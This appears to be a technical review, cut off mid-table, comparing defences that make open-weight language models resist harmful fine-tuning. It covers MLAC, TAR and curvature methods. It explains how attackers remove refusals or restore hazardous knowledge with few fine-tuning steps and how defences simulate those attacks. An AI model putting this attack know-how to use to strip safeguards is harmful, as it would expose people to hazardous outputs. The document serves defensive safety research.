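# Making language models resist harmful fine-tuning: meta-learning, adversarial perturbation and curvature methods compared

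## Why fine-tuning undoes safety training, and what a defence must achieve

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model, usually on a small dataset and for a particular purpose. In harmful fine-tuning, an attacker trains a released model on harmful examples to remove its safeguards or teach it a harmful task. A safeguard here means any trained-in property that an attacker wants to remove, such as a habit of refusing or a lack of hazardous knowledge. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives an attacker's changes to the weights.

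Ordinary safeguards have very little resistance to harmful fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few dozen steps of hostile training have consistently been enough to undo state-of-the-art safety training. The same is true of unlearning, which is training meant to delete specific knowledge. Since 2022, researchers have been trying to prepare models before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails, or at least requires substantial resources.

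### How fine-tuning changes a model

Training needs a number for how wrong the model is, and that number is the loss. For a language model the loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the words of a target answer, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each correct next word. (Strictly these are tokens, which can be fragments of words.) A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The gradient records, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. A gradient step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

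$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters, $L$ the loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and common optimisers refine this formula. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

Harmful loss is the same quantity measured on harmful answers. A model that refuses gives those answers a low probability, so its harmful loss is high, and the attacker takes gradient steps to lower it.

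Full-parameter fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added on top of them. In place of a weight matrix $W$, the model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $B$ has 16 columns, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It therefore needs much less memory, which is why both attackers and other users like it.

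The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, and the Hessian describes the curvature, or how that slope changes as the parameters move. Take a model with one parameter and the loss $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$. Its graph is a bowl with the bottom at zero. Its slope is $a\theta$ and its Hessian is the single number $a$, which is large for a steep, narrow bowl and small for a wide, shallow one. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta a$. In a shallow bowl, each step therefore moves $\theta$ only slightly closer to zero, while in a steep one, any learning rate above $2/a$ makes each step overshoot zero by more than the last. A real model has billions of parameters, so its Hessian is a matrix with an entry for every pair of them, and the surface can be steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The same learning rate applies in every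 direction, so a rate low enough for the steepest makes very slow progress along the flattest.

### Why refusals come off so easily

The attacker's job is easy partly because fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody is attacking the model. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary, harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 examples of everyday instructions or code, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. Full-parameter fine-tuning on the same kinds of data raised compliance to between 54% and 84%.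 Training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, so the kind of data matters.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe on each original model, a simple linear classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activations. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it worked almost perfectly in all 138, including one model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last position before the answer, the probe kept a median of only 38% of its original separation in the models with weakened refusals. A probe can show what information the activations carry, but not whether the model uses it. Still, the result at the last word makes it unlikely that these models had lost the information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless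 ones.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a compatible conclusion using different methods. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They copied activations between the safe model and its fine-tuned version, and found that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused or complied. A handful of safety examples restored the refusals. On this account, safety training mainly adds a connection between recognising harm and refusing, and leaves intact the model's ability to give the harmful answer, so an attacker with harmful data only has to break that connection.

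*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on curvature, for why training on unrelated material damages safety even when safety depends on only a few directions in parameter space. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random update is almost perpendicular to any few directions. The first steps of fine-tuning may therefore miss the ones that matter for safety, but the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path towards them. Under the paper's conditions, displacement along these directions grows at least as fast as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The damage grows with the square of the displacement, and so at least as fast as $t^4$. The theorem covers only early training, and its main form assumes that the model starts out exactly optimal on its safety objectives. It makes sudden collapse plausible but does not predict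 the step at which a given model will fail.

### Two kinds of attacker

Research on harmful fine-tuning works with two threat models, and a defence that suits one can be useless in the other.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and change them, choosing the data, loss, optimiser, learning rate and duration of training. Filters shipped with the model do not help, since the user can switch them off. The developer also cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with over three million downloads a month. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, because a model that has lost its fluency is of little use. A defence can therefore succeed either by keeping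 the loss on harmful data high or by making the attack ruin the model's general ability.

In a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights and trains the model on data that a customer uploads. As Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, the customer controls only the dataset, part of which may be harmful, by design or through carelessness. The provider chooses the algorithm and its settings, can filter the data, and can repair the model afterwards. This setting has shaped much of the literature, but OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service, a prominent example. It closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and will accept no new jobs from remaining customers from 6 January 2027.

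Once a model's weights are open, the provider can rely only on defences built in before release. Filtering the fine-tuning data or repairing the model afterwards requires someone trustworthy to run the training. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for stress-testing safeguards, therefore concentrates on pre-release defences.

Open weights also let the attacker move last. The defender commits to one set of weights, and the attacker can study them before deciding how to train and for how long. Zloczower and colleagues call the defender the first mover, which is a severe disadvantage because the defender cannot extend the defence in response to a longer attack. Every defence has an attack horizon, the number of training steps for which its developers simulated an attacker or tested against one, and the attacker can train past it. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen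 defences and found that each relied on limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a perturbation of bounded size, which a real attacker doesn't have to follow after release.

### What counts as success

Rosati and colleagues (2024) set out the field's usual checklist in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They call a model immunized if it meets four conditions, the last of which is optional.

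Resistance comes first. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness $f$ and a highest acceptable value $\phi$. Write $M^*_t$ for the immunized model after $t$ steps of harmful training. Strong resistance means that $f(M^*_t) \le \phi$ for every $t$, however long the attacker goes on. Weak resistance concedes that the model will cross the threshold eventually and tries to postpone the moment. *Representation Noising* (2024), which turns the checklist into a working defence, states the aim as making the smallest number of steps to a successful attack,

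$$t_{\min} = \min\{\,t : f(M^*_t) > \phi\,\},$$

as large as possible. The minimum matters. A defence that holds for 10,000 steps at one learning rate and for 50 at another has a $t_{\min}$ of 50 at best, since the attacker will find the better rate.

The second condition, stability, requires the immunized model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original did. Without it, a model that outputs noise would count as perfectly resistant. For stability, defences usually include a retain loss, a term in the training objective that keeps the model useful on harmless tasks.

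The third condition is generalisation. The defender will not have the attacker's dataset, so resistance built with one set of harmful examples has to hold against others. Rosati and colleagues distinguish generalisation to unseen examples from the same domain, such as new toxic text after training on toxic text, from generalisation to a different domain, such as harmful question answering. They leave open how much generalisation across domains is realistic to expect.

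Trainability requires that harmless fine-tuning still work at close to its normal speed. This condition is optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune at all is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. But people download open models largely to adapt them, and Rosati and colleagues expect that users with innocent purposes would be under pressure to break a defence that stopped them from doing so.

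They advise testers to simulate attacks at learning rates ranging from too low to learn anything to high enough to wreck the model, and to design attacks with knowledge of the defence. For example, if a guarantee assumes gradient descent, they suggest trying Newton's method, which sets each step by dividing the slope by the curvature. In the one-parameter bowl above, Newton's method reaches the bottom in a single step, however shallow the bowl.

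Strong resistance is probably out of reach for released weights. An attacker can always discard them and train a new model from scratch, so no defence can make a harmful model cost more than that. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford this from their framework and leave them to compute governance, meaning policy on access to large-scale computing. Casper and colleagues go further and hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The practical aim is therefore to make the attack onerous. Attacks now cost far less than training from scratch, so defences have a lot of room to improve. The number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs is a poor measure of that improvement, because Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also leave open whether having to collect harmful training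 data would deter many attackers.

Five datasets and scoring tools supply most of the numbers in this field:

- WMDP is a multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber weapons; with four options per question, guessing scores about 25%.
- MMLU is a four-option test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, which researchers use to check stability; MMLU-Pro is a harder version.
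- BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers with harm labels, which serves both as attack data and, through an accompanying classifier, as the basis of the "harmful score", the share of a model's answers that the classifier flags.
- HarmBench is a set of harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses.
- StrongREJECT grades each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is.

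A harmfulness score means little without a capability score. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost capability, some attacked models scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT but had become too weak to give a criminal much practical help. Their main results therefore count only attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

The defences fall into three families. Meta-learning methods, beginning with MLAC in 2022, simulate the attack during training. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on harmful data, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that this simulated attack gains little. Perturbation methods train the model to stay safe under the worst disturbance of a limited size to its activations or weights. Curvature methods reshape the loss surface that the attacker must descend. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025)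 does this by raising the condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest to its smallest singular value. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also takes account of plateaus, where harmful loss is high and its gradient is small.

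## MLAC: a small model trained to resist learning one task

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) is the earliest of the meta-learning defences. Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues introduced it in a 2022 machine-learning workshop paper, *Self-Destructing Models*. They tested it on a text classifier more than a thousand times smaller than an ordinary chat model, and the "harmful" task was guessing a person's gender from a professional biography. At that size the whole mechanism is easy to follow, including the parts that require too much computation in larger models.

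### Task blocking and its two costs

Mitchell and colleagues aim to train a model that is hard to adapt to a harmful task but still performs well on the desired ones. They call this goal task blocking, and they call a model trained this way a self-destructing model. Blocking has fully succeeded when the released weights give the attacker no advantage over training a new model from scratch.

The name now causes some confusion. Ideally, a model trained this way learns the harmful task no better than an untrained network would, but nothing in it breaks under attack. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) credits the 2022 work with the concept but uses the phrase for a model whose general ability collapses under harmful fine-tuning. Its method, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses point in opposite directions. A step that lowers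 the harmful loss then raises the loss on ordinary tasks. Zloczower and colleagues also reserve "self-destruction" for defences that make capability collapse. They class MLAC as "anchoring", their term for defences that try to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour at all.

Task blocking can raise two kinds of cost, and the first is data. Suppose the attacker has a set $D_n$ of $n$ labelled examples and can choose among a set $F$ of fine-tuning procedures. Write $f(\theta, D_n)$ for the model that procedure $f$ produces from starting weights $\theta$, and $M$ for its performance on the harmful task. The few-shot improvement is

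$$E^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f\in F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f\in F} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big),$$

where $\theta_r$ is a set of random weights. The attacker tries everything in $F$ from both starting points and keeps the best result from each, so a larger $F$ stands for an attacker with more resources. If 100 examples took the released model to 75% accuracy and a random one to 62%, the improvement would be 13 points. At zero, the released weights are worth nothing for this task. Below zero they are a handicap, and the attacker would do better to start from random weights. Mitchell and colleagues therefore take any value of zero or less as the ideal, and average the measure over several dataset sizes.

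The other cost is compute, which matters when data is cheap. With enough examples even a random network may learn the task, so the released weights save the attacker time instead of adding accuracy. Here the comparison fixes a level of performance $p$ and asks what it costs to get there:

$$E^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(F, \theta_r, p) - C(F, \theta, p)$$

$C$ can count arithmetic operations, training steps, hours or the number of settings the attacker has to try. Mitchell and colleagues define this measure but leave it for future work. Their experiment deals only with data.

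Attacks with little data are a real concern. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), Henderson reports that he and his collaborators overrode many of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo safeguards with ten harmful examples, for $0.20. But the random baseline is a much harsher standard for a chat model than for a classifier. A couple of hundred examples can teach a random network something about sorting biographies into two groups, but not how to write English. Any model that still writes fluently will almost certainly be better than the random network at producing harmful text, so its few-shot improvement will stay above zero however good the defence.

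### Reversing MAML

MLAC takes its structure from a method with the opposite purpose. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, set out to make models easy to fine-tune. Their method is known as MAML, and Finn is also an author of the MLAC paper. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. MAML lowers the loss that the model will have after a fine-tuning step:

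$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

Each $L_i$ is the loss on a different task. An inner loop takes a fine-tuning step on each task, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights $\theta$ to lower the loss after that step. In one demonstration, where the tasks were sine waves of varying height and phase, a small network trained with MAML could estimate a new wave from five points. Training simulated only one fine-tuning step, but the network kept improving when Finn and colleagues fine-tuned it for more steps. MLAC depends on a similar effect, because the defender can simulate only a short attack and has to hope that the resistance carries over to a long one.

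MLAC keeps the two loops but reverses the sign for the harmful task, so that fine-tuning on it achieves less. The model has a shared body with weights $\theta$, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and small prediction heads on top, one for the desired task and one for the harmful task. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The defender samples a fine-tuning procedure to stand in for the attacker, such as $K$ steps of Adam, a widely used optimiser.
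2. Starting from the current weights, the simulated attacker takes $K$ steps on harmful data. This produces a series of attacked models with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$.
3. The defender measures the harmful loss $L_h$ of each attacked model on a separate batch of harmful data, and the desired-task loss $L_d$ at the weights from before the attack.
4. An outer step changes $\theta$ to lower the desired loss and raise the average harmful loss after adaptation.
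5. A step in the opposite direction improves the attacker, by adjusting the harmful head and the attacker's learning rate to lower the same harmful losses.

For the body of the model, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_h(\theta_k).$$

The desired loss serves as the retain loss. The simulated attacker has to improve during training because almost any weights would look resistant if its learning rate were fixed at a value far too low.

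Steps 2 and 3 need harmful data, so the defender must know in advance what to block. Mitchell and colleagues accept this limit and compare their approach to red teaming, where developers play the attacker to find harms before release. They let the model's creator decide which uses count as harmful.

When a task has only two possible answers, raising the harmful loss can also help the attacker. If the model always gives the correct gender a probability of 0.01, the attacker can get a nearly perfect classifier by swapping the two labels, even though the loss of 4.6 looks like excellent blocking. The model can be wrong this consistently only if it still has the information needed to identify gender.

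Mitchell and colleagues prevent this with a calibration step. Before computing the harmful loss, they use the true labels to fit the best linear correction to the attacked model's outputs, with a matrix $W$ whose entries lie between $-1$ and $1$. The correction can swap the two outputs, so a model that is always wrong now receives a low loss and the defender gains nothing from it. The correction can also set every output to zero, which gives each gender a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, so the calibrated loss can never exceed 0.69. It gets close to 0.69 only when the outputs are of little use for telling the genders apart.

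A ceiling also helps because pushing a loss up without limit can make training diverge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) later found this fault, among others, in the negated loss. In the MLAC experiment, calibration made only a modest difference to the blocking.

### The gradient through one attack step

The outer loop has to work out how a small change in the starting weights alters the harmful loss after the attack. For a single inner step of plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives the answer. The attacked weights are

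$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L_h(\theta).$$

Now shift the starting point by a small amount $\delta$. The first term shifts by $\delta$. The gradient changes too, because the slope is different at the new starting point, and to first order it changes by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the harmful loss at $\theta$. The attacked weights therefore move by $\delta - \eta H\delta$, or $(I-\eta H)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The gradient of the post-attack loss with respect to the starting weights is then

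$$\nabla_\theta L_h(\theta') = (I - \eta H)\,\nabla L_h(\theta').$$

The last factor is the harmful gradient at the adapted weights, which the attack produces. The bracketed term converts this gradient into a change to the initial weights.

So curvature already appears in the first meta-learning defence. In the one-parameter bowl with curvature $a$, the bracket equals $1-\eta a$, the same factor by which a gradient step multiplies $\theta$. Where the bowl is nearly flat, the factor is close to one, and almost all of the distance that the defender puts between the model and the bottom remains after the attacker's step. At $a = 1/\eta$ the factor is zero, and the attacker reaches the bottom in one step from any starting point, so the defender gains nothing by moving it.

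A real network's curvature varies from place to place, and this gives the defender more to work with. Expanding the post-attack loss for a small step gives

$$L_h(\theta') \approx L_h(\theta) - \eta\,\|g\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g,$$

where $g$ is the harmful gradient at the starting weights. The loss after the attack can stay high because it started high, because the gradient is small, or because strong curvature along the gradient makes the step overshoot. The MLAC objective does not favour any of these routes over the others. Overshooting should be the hardest to rely on, since the simulated attacker adjusts its own learning rate during training and can learn to take smaller steps. Curvature methods, by contrast, write the shape of the loss surface into the objective directly.

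For longer attacks the brackets multiply. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write out the exact gradient for MAML. With $K$ inner steps and $\theta_0 = \theta$, it has the form

$$\nabla_\theta L_h(\theta_K) = (I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_h(\theta_K),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian at $\theta_k$, computed on the data batch for that step. This holds for plain gradient descent; Adam also rescales each step, which makes the brackets more complicated.

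Nichol and colleagues also worked out what this gradient does on average when the total distance travelled is small. In MAML, it lowers the loss at the starting weights and makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions, so that a step on one batch also helps with the next. MLAC reverses the sign for the harmful task, so the starting loss rises and what the attacker learns from one batch of harmful examples transfers less well to another. This plausibly explains why the defence should be strongest when the attacker has little data, though the explanation relies on an approximation that fails for long attacks.

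Computing the exact gradient requires multiplying each Hessian by a vector. A program can do this without writing out the whole Hessian, but each product takes an extra backward pass through the network. For this reason, Nichol and colleagues consider MAML poorly suited to problems with many inner steps. A faster approximation replaces every bracket with $I$ and uses only the gradient at the adapted weights. When Finn and colleagues tried it on an image-recognition benchmark, it sped up the network computation by about a third, and accuracy with one example per class was 48.1%, compared with 48.7% for the exact method. The curvature terms therefore contributed very little on this benchmark. The MLAC experiment did not examine whether the same is true when the goal is to prevent learning.

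### The gender experiment

Mitchell and colleagues used BERT-tiny to save compute. BERT is a family of Google models that turn text into features for tasks such as classification, rather than writing answers as a chat model does. *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) lists the tiny version as having two layers and 4.4 million parameters, compared with 110 million parameters for the base version.

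The data came from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations to study gender bias in automated hiring. The desired task was to identify each person's profession, and the task to block was to identify their gender. Mitchell and colleagues chose this pair mainly as a demonstration, but they point out that a government could persecute a minority using a system that infers people's identity from text.

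With pronouns left in the biographies, a randomly initialised model needed only ten examples to identify gender with over 90% accuracy. Pretraining could add almost nothing to that, so there was almost no benefit for MLAC to block. Mitchell and colleagues therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their". Such text still contains less direct clues to gender. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, their occupation classifiers still performed differently for men and women.

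MLAC training ran for 50,000 outer steps. The attacker then received between 20 and 200 labelled biographies and ran 50 fine-tuning trials to search for the best learning rate, batch size, maximum number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. Mitchell and colleagues repeated this search six times with different random seeds and subsets of the data. They also made the test harder for the defence by letting the attacker choose its settings by their accuracy on the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with 20 examples could not do.

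With an inner loop of $K=16$ steps, the attacked model identified gender about as well as a randomly initialised one at every dataset size. The few-shot improvement was therefore close to zero, which is the goal of task blocking. Profession accuracy did not suffer. It was higher than that of BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples, but this baseline is easy to beat because MLAC trains on the profession task throughout.

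The more informative comparison is with $K=0$, where the defender simulates no attack. Without calibration, this is adversarial censoring, a method from *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015). An adversary tries to read the unwanted attribute from the model's internal representation, and the model is trained to make it fail. Censoring had no apparent effect on how well the attacker did after fine-tuning. Removing information from a model's current representation is evidently not enough to make it hard to relearn, and here only simulated fine-tuning did that.

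Simulating 16 attack steps was enough to resist attackers who trained for up to 1,000. This is encouraging, but the longer attack was weaker than it sounds, because the attacker never had more than 200 biographies and so went over the same ones at least five times. The test doesn't show whether the defense would hold against an attacker with thousands of new examples.

The attacks were also limited to forms of ordinary fine-tuning, and Mitchell and colleagues left more advanced ways of adapting a model to future work. They did not test whether a blocked model remains easy to fine-tune for harmless purposes, a condition that Rosati and colleagues later called trainability. In his 2023 article, Henderson described the whole area as "extremely nascent".

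## TAR: rehearsing the attack on a large language model

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) applies MLAC's two loops to a working chat model. Tamirisa and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta about 1,800 times the size of BERT-tiny. Adversarial training usually means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. They describe TAR as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's weights instead of its inputs.

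In parallel work, *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to small image classifiers and generators, using simulated attacks of 50 steps. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on a blocked set of images, the protected classifier reached at most 15.2% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for a network trained from scratch and about 85% for the unprotected model.

TAR assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and fine-tunes them on a limited budget, such as 500 steps. It does not cover jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a safeguard, or attackers who could pay for a large part of the original training. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to two safeguards: a lack of hazardous knowledge, measured with WMDP, and the refusal of harmful requests, measured with HarmBench.

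### The two stages of training

The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use a method called Random Mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token. Training on hazardous text then pushes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, towards these vectors. A standard next-word loss on harmless text limits the damage to the model's other abilities. In an August 2024 version of the experiments, Random Mapping alone lowered the model's score on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 59.4% on average.

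The second stage adds the resistance. It has 750 outer steps, and each one goes as follows:

1. The defender picks an attack at random from a small set. For biosecurity there are six, made from three kinds of training data and two learning rates. One kind of data starts with harmless text and switches to hazardous text partway through.
2. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, the simulated attacker takes 64 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning.
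3. At regular points along the way, for example every fourth step, the defender measures a tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ on a batch of hazardous text that the attacker has not trained on.
4. The defender goes back to $\theta$, measures the retain loss on harmless text, and updates $\theta$ with the gradients of both losses.

Measuring every four steps saves computation, because the weights at each measurement are the outcome of an attack of that length. A single run of 64 steps therefore gives sixteen attacks of different lengths, which would take 544 steps to run separately. The sixteen are not independent, since each continues the one before. Even so, 750 rounds add up to 48,000 simulated attack steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues needed eight data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each to train a model of this size.

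The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}}).$$

Here $A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the weights an attack produces from $\theta$. $D_{\text{TR}}$ is the held-out hazardous text and $D_{\text{retain}}$ the harmless text. The two $\lambda$s scale the tamper-resistance loss and the retain loss, and are 4 and 1 respectively for biosecurity and cybersecurity.

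The retain loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell(x_i;\theta) + \big\lVert h(x_i;\theta) - h(x_i;\theta_{\text{safe}})\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

The sum runs over a batch of $n$ harmless texts $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the usual next-word loss. The other term penalises the squared distance between the hidden states $h(x_i;\theta)$ and those of the model after the first stage, whose weights are $\theta_{\text{safe}}$. The model therefore has to process harmless text in much the same way as before, as well as predict it accurately. When Tamirisa and colleagues left this term out in the August experiments, the defence got worse on both measures. The model's MMLU score fell from 54.9% to 49.6%, and its biosecurity score after attack rose from 31.3% to 38.7%.

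### The straight-through gradient

The exact gradient of a post-attack loss contains one factor of $(I - \eta H_k)$ for every attack step. Tamirisa and colleagues doubted that they could compute this gradient for 64 steps and eight billion parameters, so they used an approximation called a straight-through estimator.

Write the outcome of the attack as the starting weights plus a shift, $\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + s(\theta)$. The exact gradient is then

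$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}\big(\theta + s(\theta)\big) = \Big(I + \frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K),$$

where $\theta_K$ denotes the weights at the end of the attack. The straight-through estimator treats the shift as a constant. Its derivative becomes zero, the bracket becomes $I$, and only $\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$ remains. In practice, the defender works out which way to move the attacked weights to improve the safeguard, and then makes that same move from the starting weights. For fine-tuning attacks this is the first-order shortcut that Finn and colleagues tried with MAML, and SOPHON uses it too.

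The approximation ignores how the attacker's path depends on the starting point. If the defender moves that point, a real attacker meets different slopes and takes a different path, which may undo part of the defender's move. In the one-parameter bowl, suppose $\eta a = 0.05$, so that each attack step removes 5% of the remaining distance to the bottom. After 64 steps, only $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%, of any change to the starting point survives. In a direction a hundred times flatter, 97% survives. The exact gradient would weight the two directions by these fractions and concentrate the defender's update on the flat one, whereas the straight-through gradient weights them equally.

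TAR never computes the terms that describe the curvature of the attacker's loss, yet it produces a loss surface that is unusually flat for the attacker. This is probably because the defender takes measurements along the whole path of each simulated attack. The updates then improve the safeguard throughout the region that these attacks cross, although no single update accounts for how the next attack will change course.

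Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order meta-learning works less well when the inner and outer loops share data, so TAR measures its loss on held-out text.

### Entropy in place of a negated loss

Tamirisa and colleagues found two faults in MLAC's negated loss when they applied it to a language model.

One risk is divergence, which Deng and colleagues explain for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the $-\log p$ loss that language models also use. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for answer $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. In ordinary training, this difference shrinks as the predictions improve, so the steps get smaller. When a defender maximises the loss instead, the gradient grows as the predictions get worse, so the steps get larger.

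Capping the loss prevents the divergence. A natural cap for Llama 3 is $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. But the other fault remained when Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss this way. The model learned to make the attacker's loss jump during the first few inner steps, but the attacker quickly brought it down again, so this kind of defence delays a real attacker by only a few steps.

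TAR instead maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack. For a probability distribution $p$ over the next token, entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token and reaches its maximum, again 11.76, when every token is equally likely. It can differ sharply from cross-entropy. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token and gives the right one a chance of one in a million, its cross-entropy is 13.8 but its entropy is almost zero. Under the negated loss, this would score as an excellent defence. MLAC's calibration step dealt with a similar problem, a classifier that is reliably wrong. The step's ceiling of 0.69 is the maximum entropy for two possible answers.

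A model that predicts hazardous text well must be fairly confident about most of its tokens, so high entropy after an attack means the attack has not succeeded. The entropy loss also lets the outer loop converge, because its gradient vanishes once the predictions are uniform. For SOPHON, Deng and colleagues chose a closely related loss that pulls a classifier's predictions towards a uniform distribution.

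With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker made progress at first, but by the end of the 750 outer steps the entropy stayed high along the entire 64-step path. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the goal as flattening the attacker's loss at a high level, whereas the negated loss had only raised the attacker's initial loss. They support this intuition with loss curves but don't prove that entropy has to behave this way.

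The plateau also continued beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one of the August 2024 tests, the attacker's loss stayed at or above 7 for all 1,000 steps, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of at most about one in 1,100. The loss stopped falling after step 200. The same attack succeeded against LLMU, an existing unlearning method, in fewer than 20 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Longer simulations tended to produce higher and longer plateaus, but they also require more computation.

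For the refusal safeguard, Tamirisa and colleagues use the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss instead of entropy, because a refusal is a fluent answer and a model with uniform predictions can only produce noise. The DPO loss is computed on pairs of answers to the same request, and it falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the other, relative to a reference model. After the simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, the loss measures how far the model still favours refusing.

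### Results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each of WMDP's three areas. They attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways each, usually for 500 steps, and repeated every attack with three random seeds. The attacks varied in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and whether they used full-parameter fine-tuning or LoRA. The MMLU scores in the table leave out subjects related to the blocked area.

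| Area | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | WMDP, LLMU after attack (average) | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
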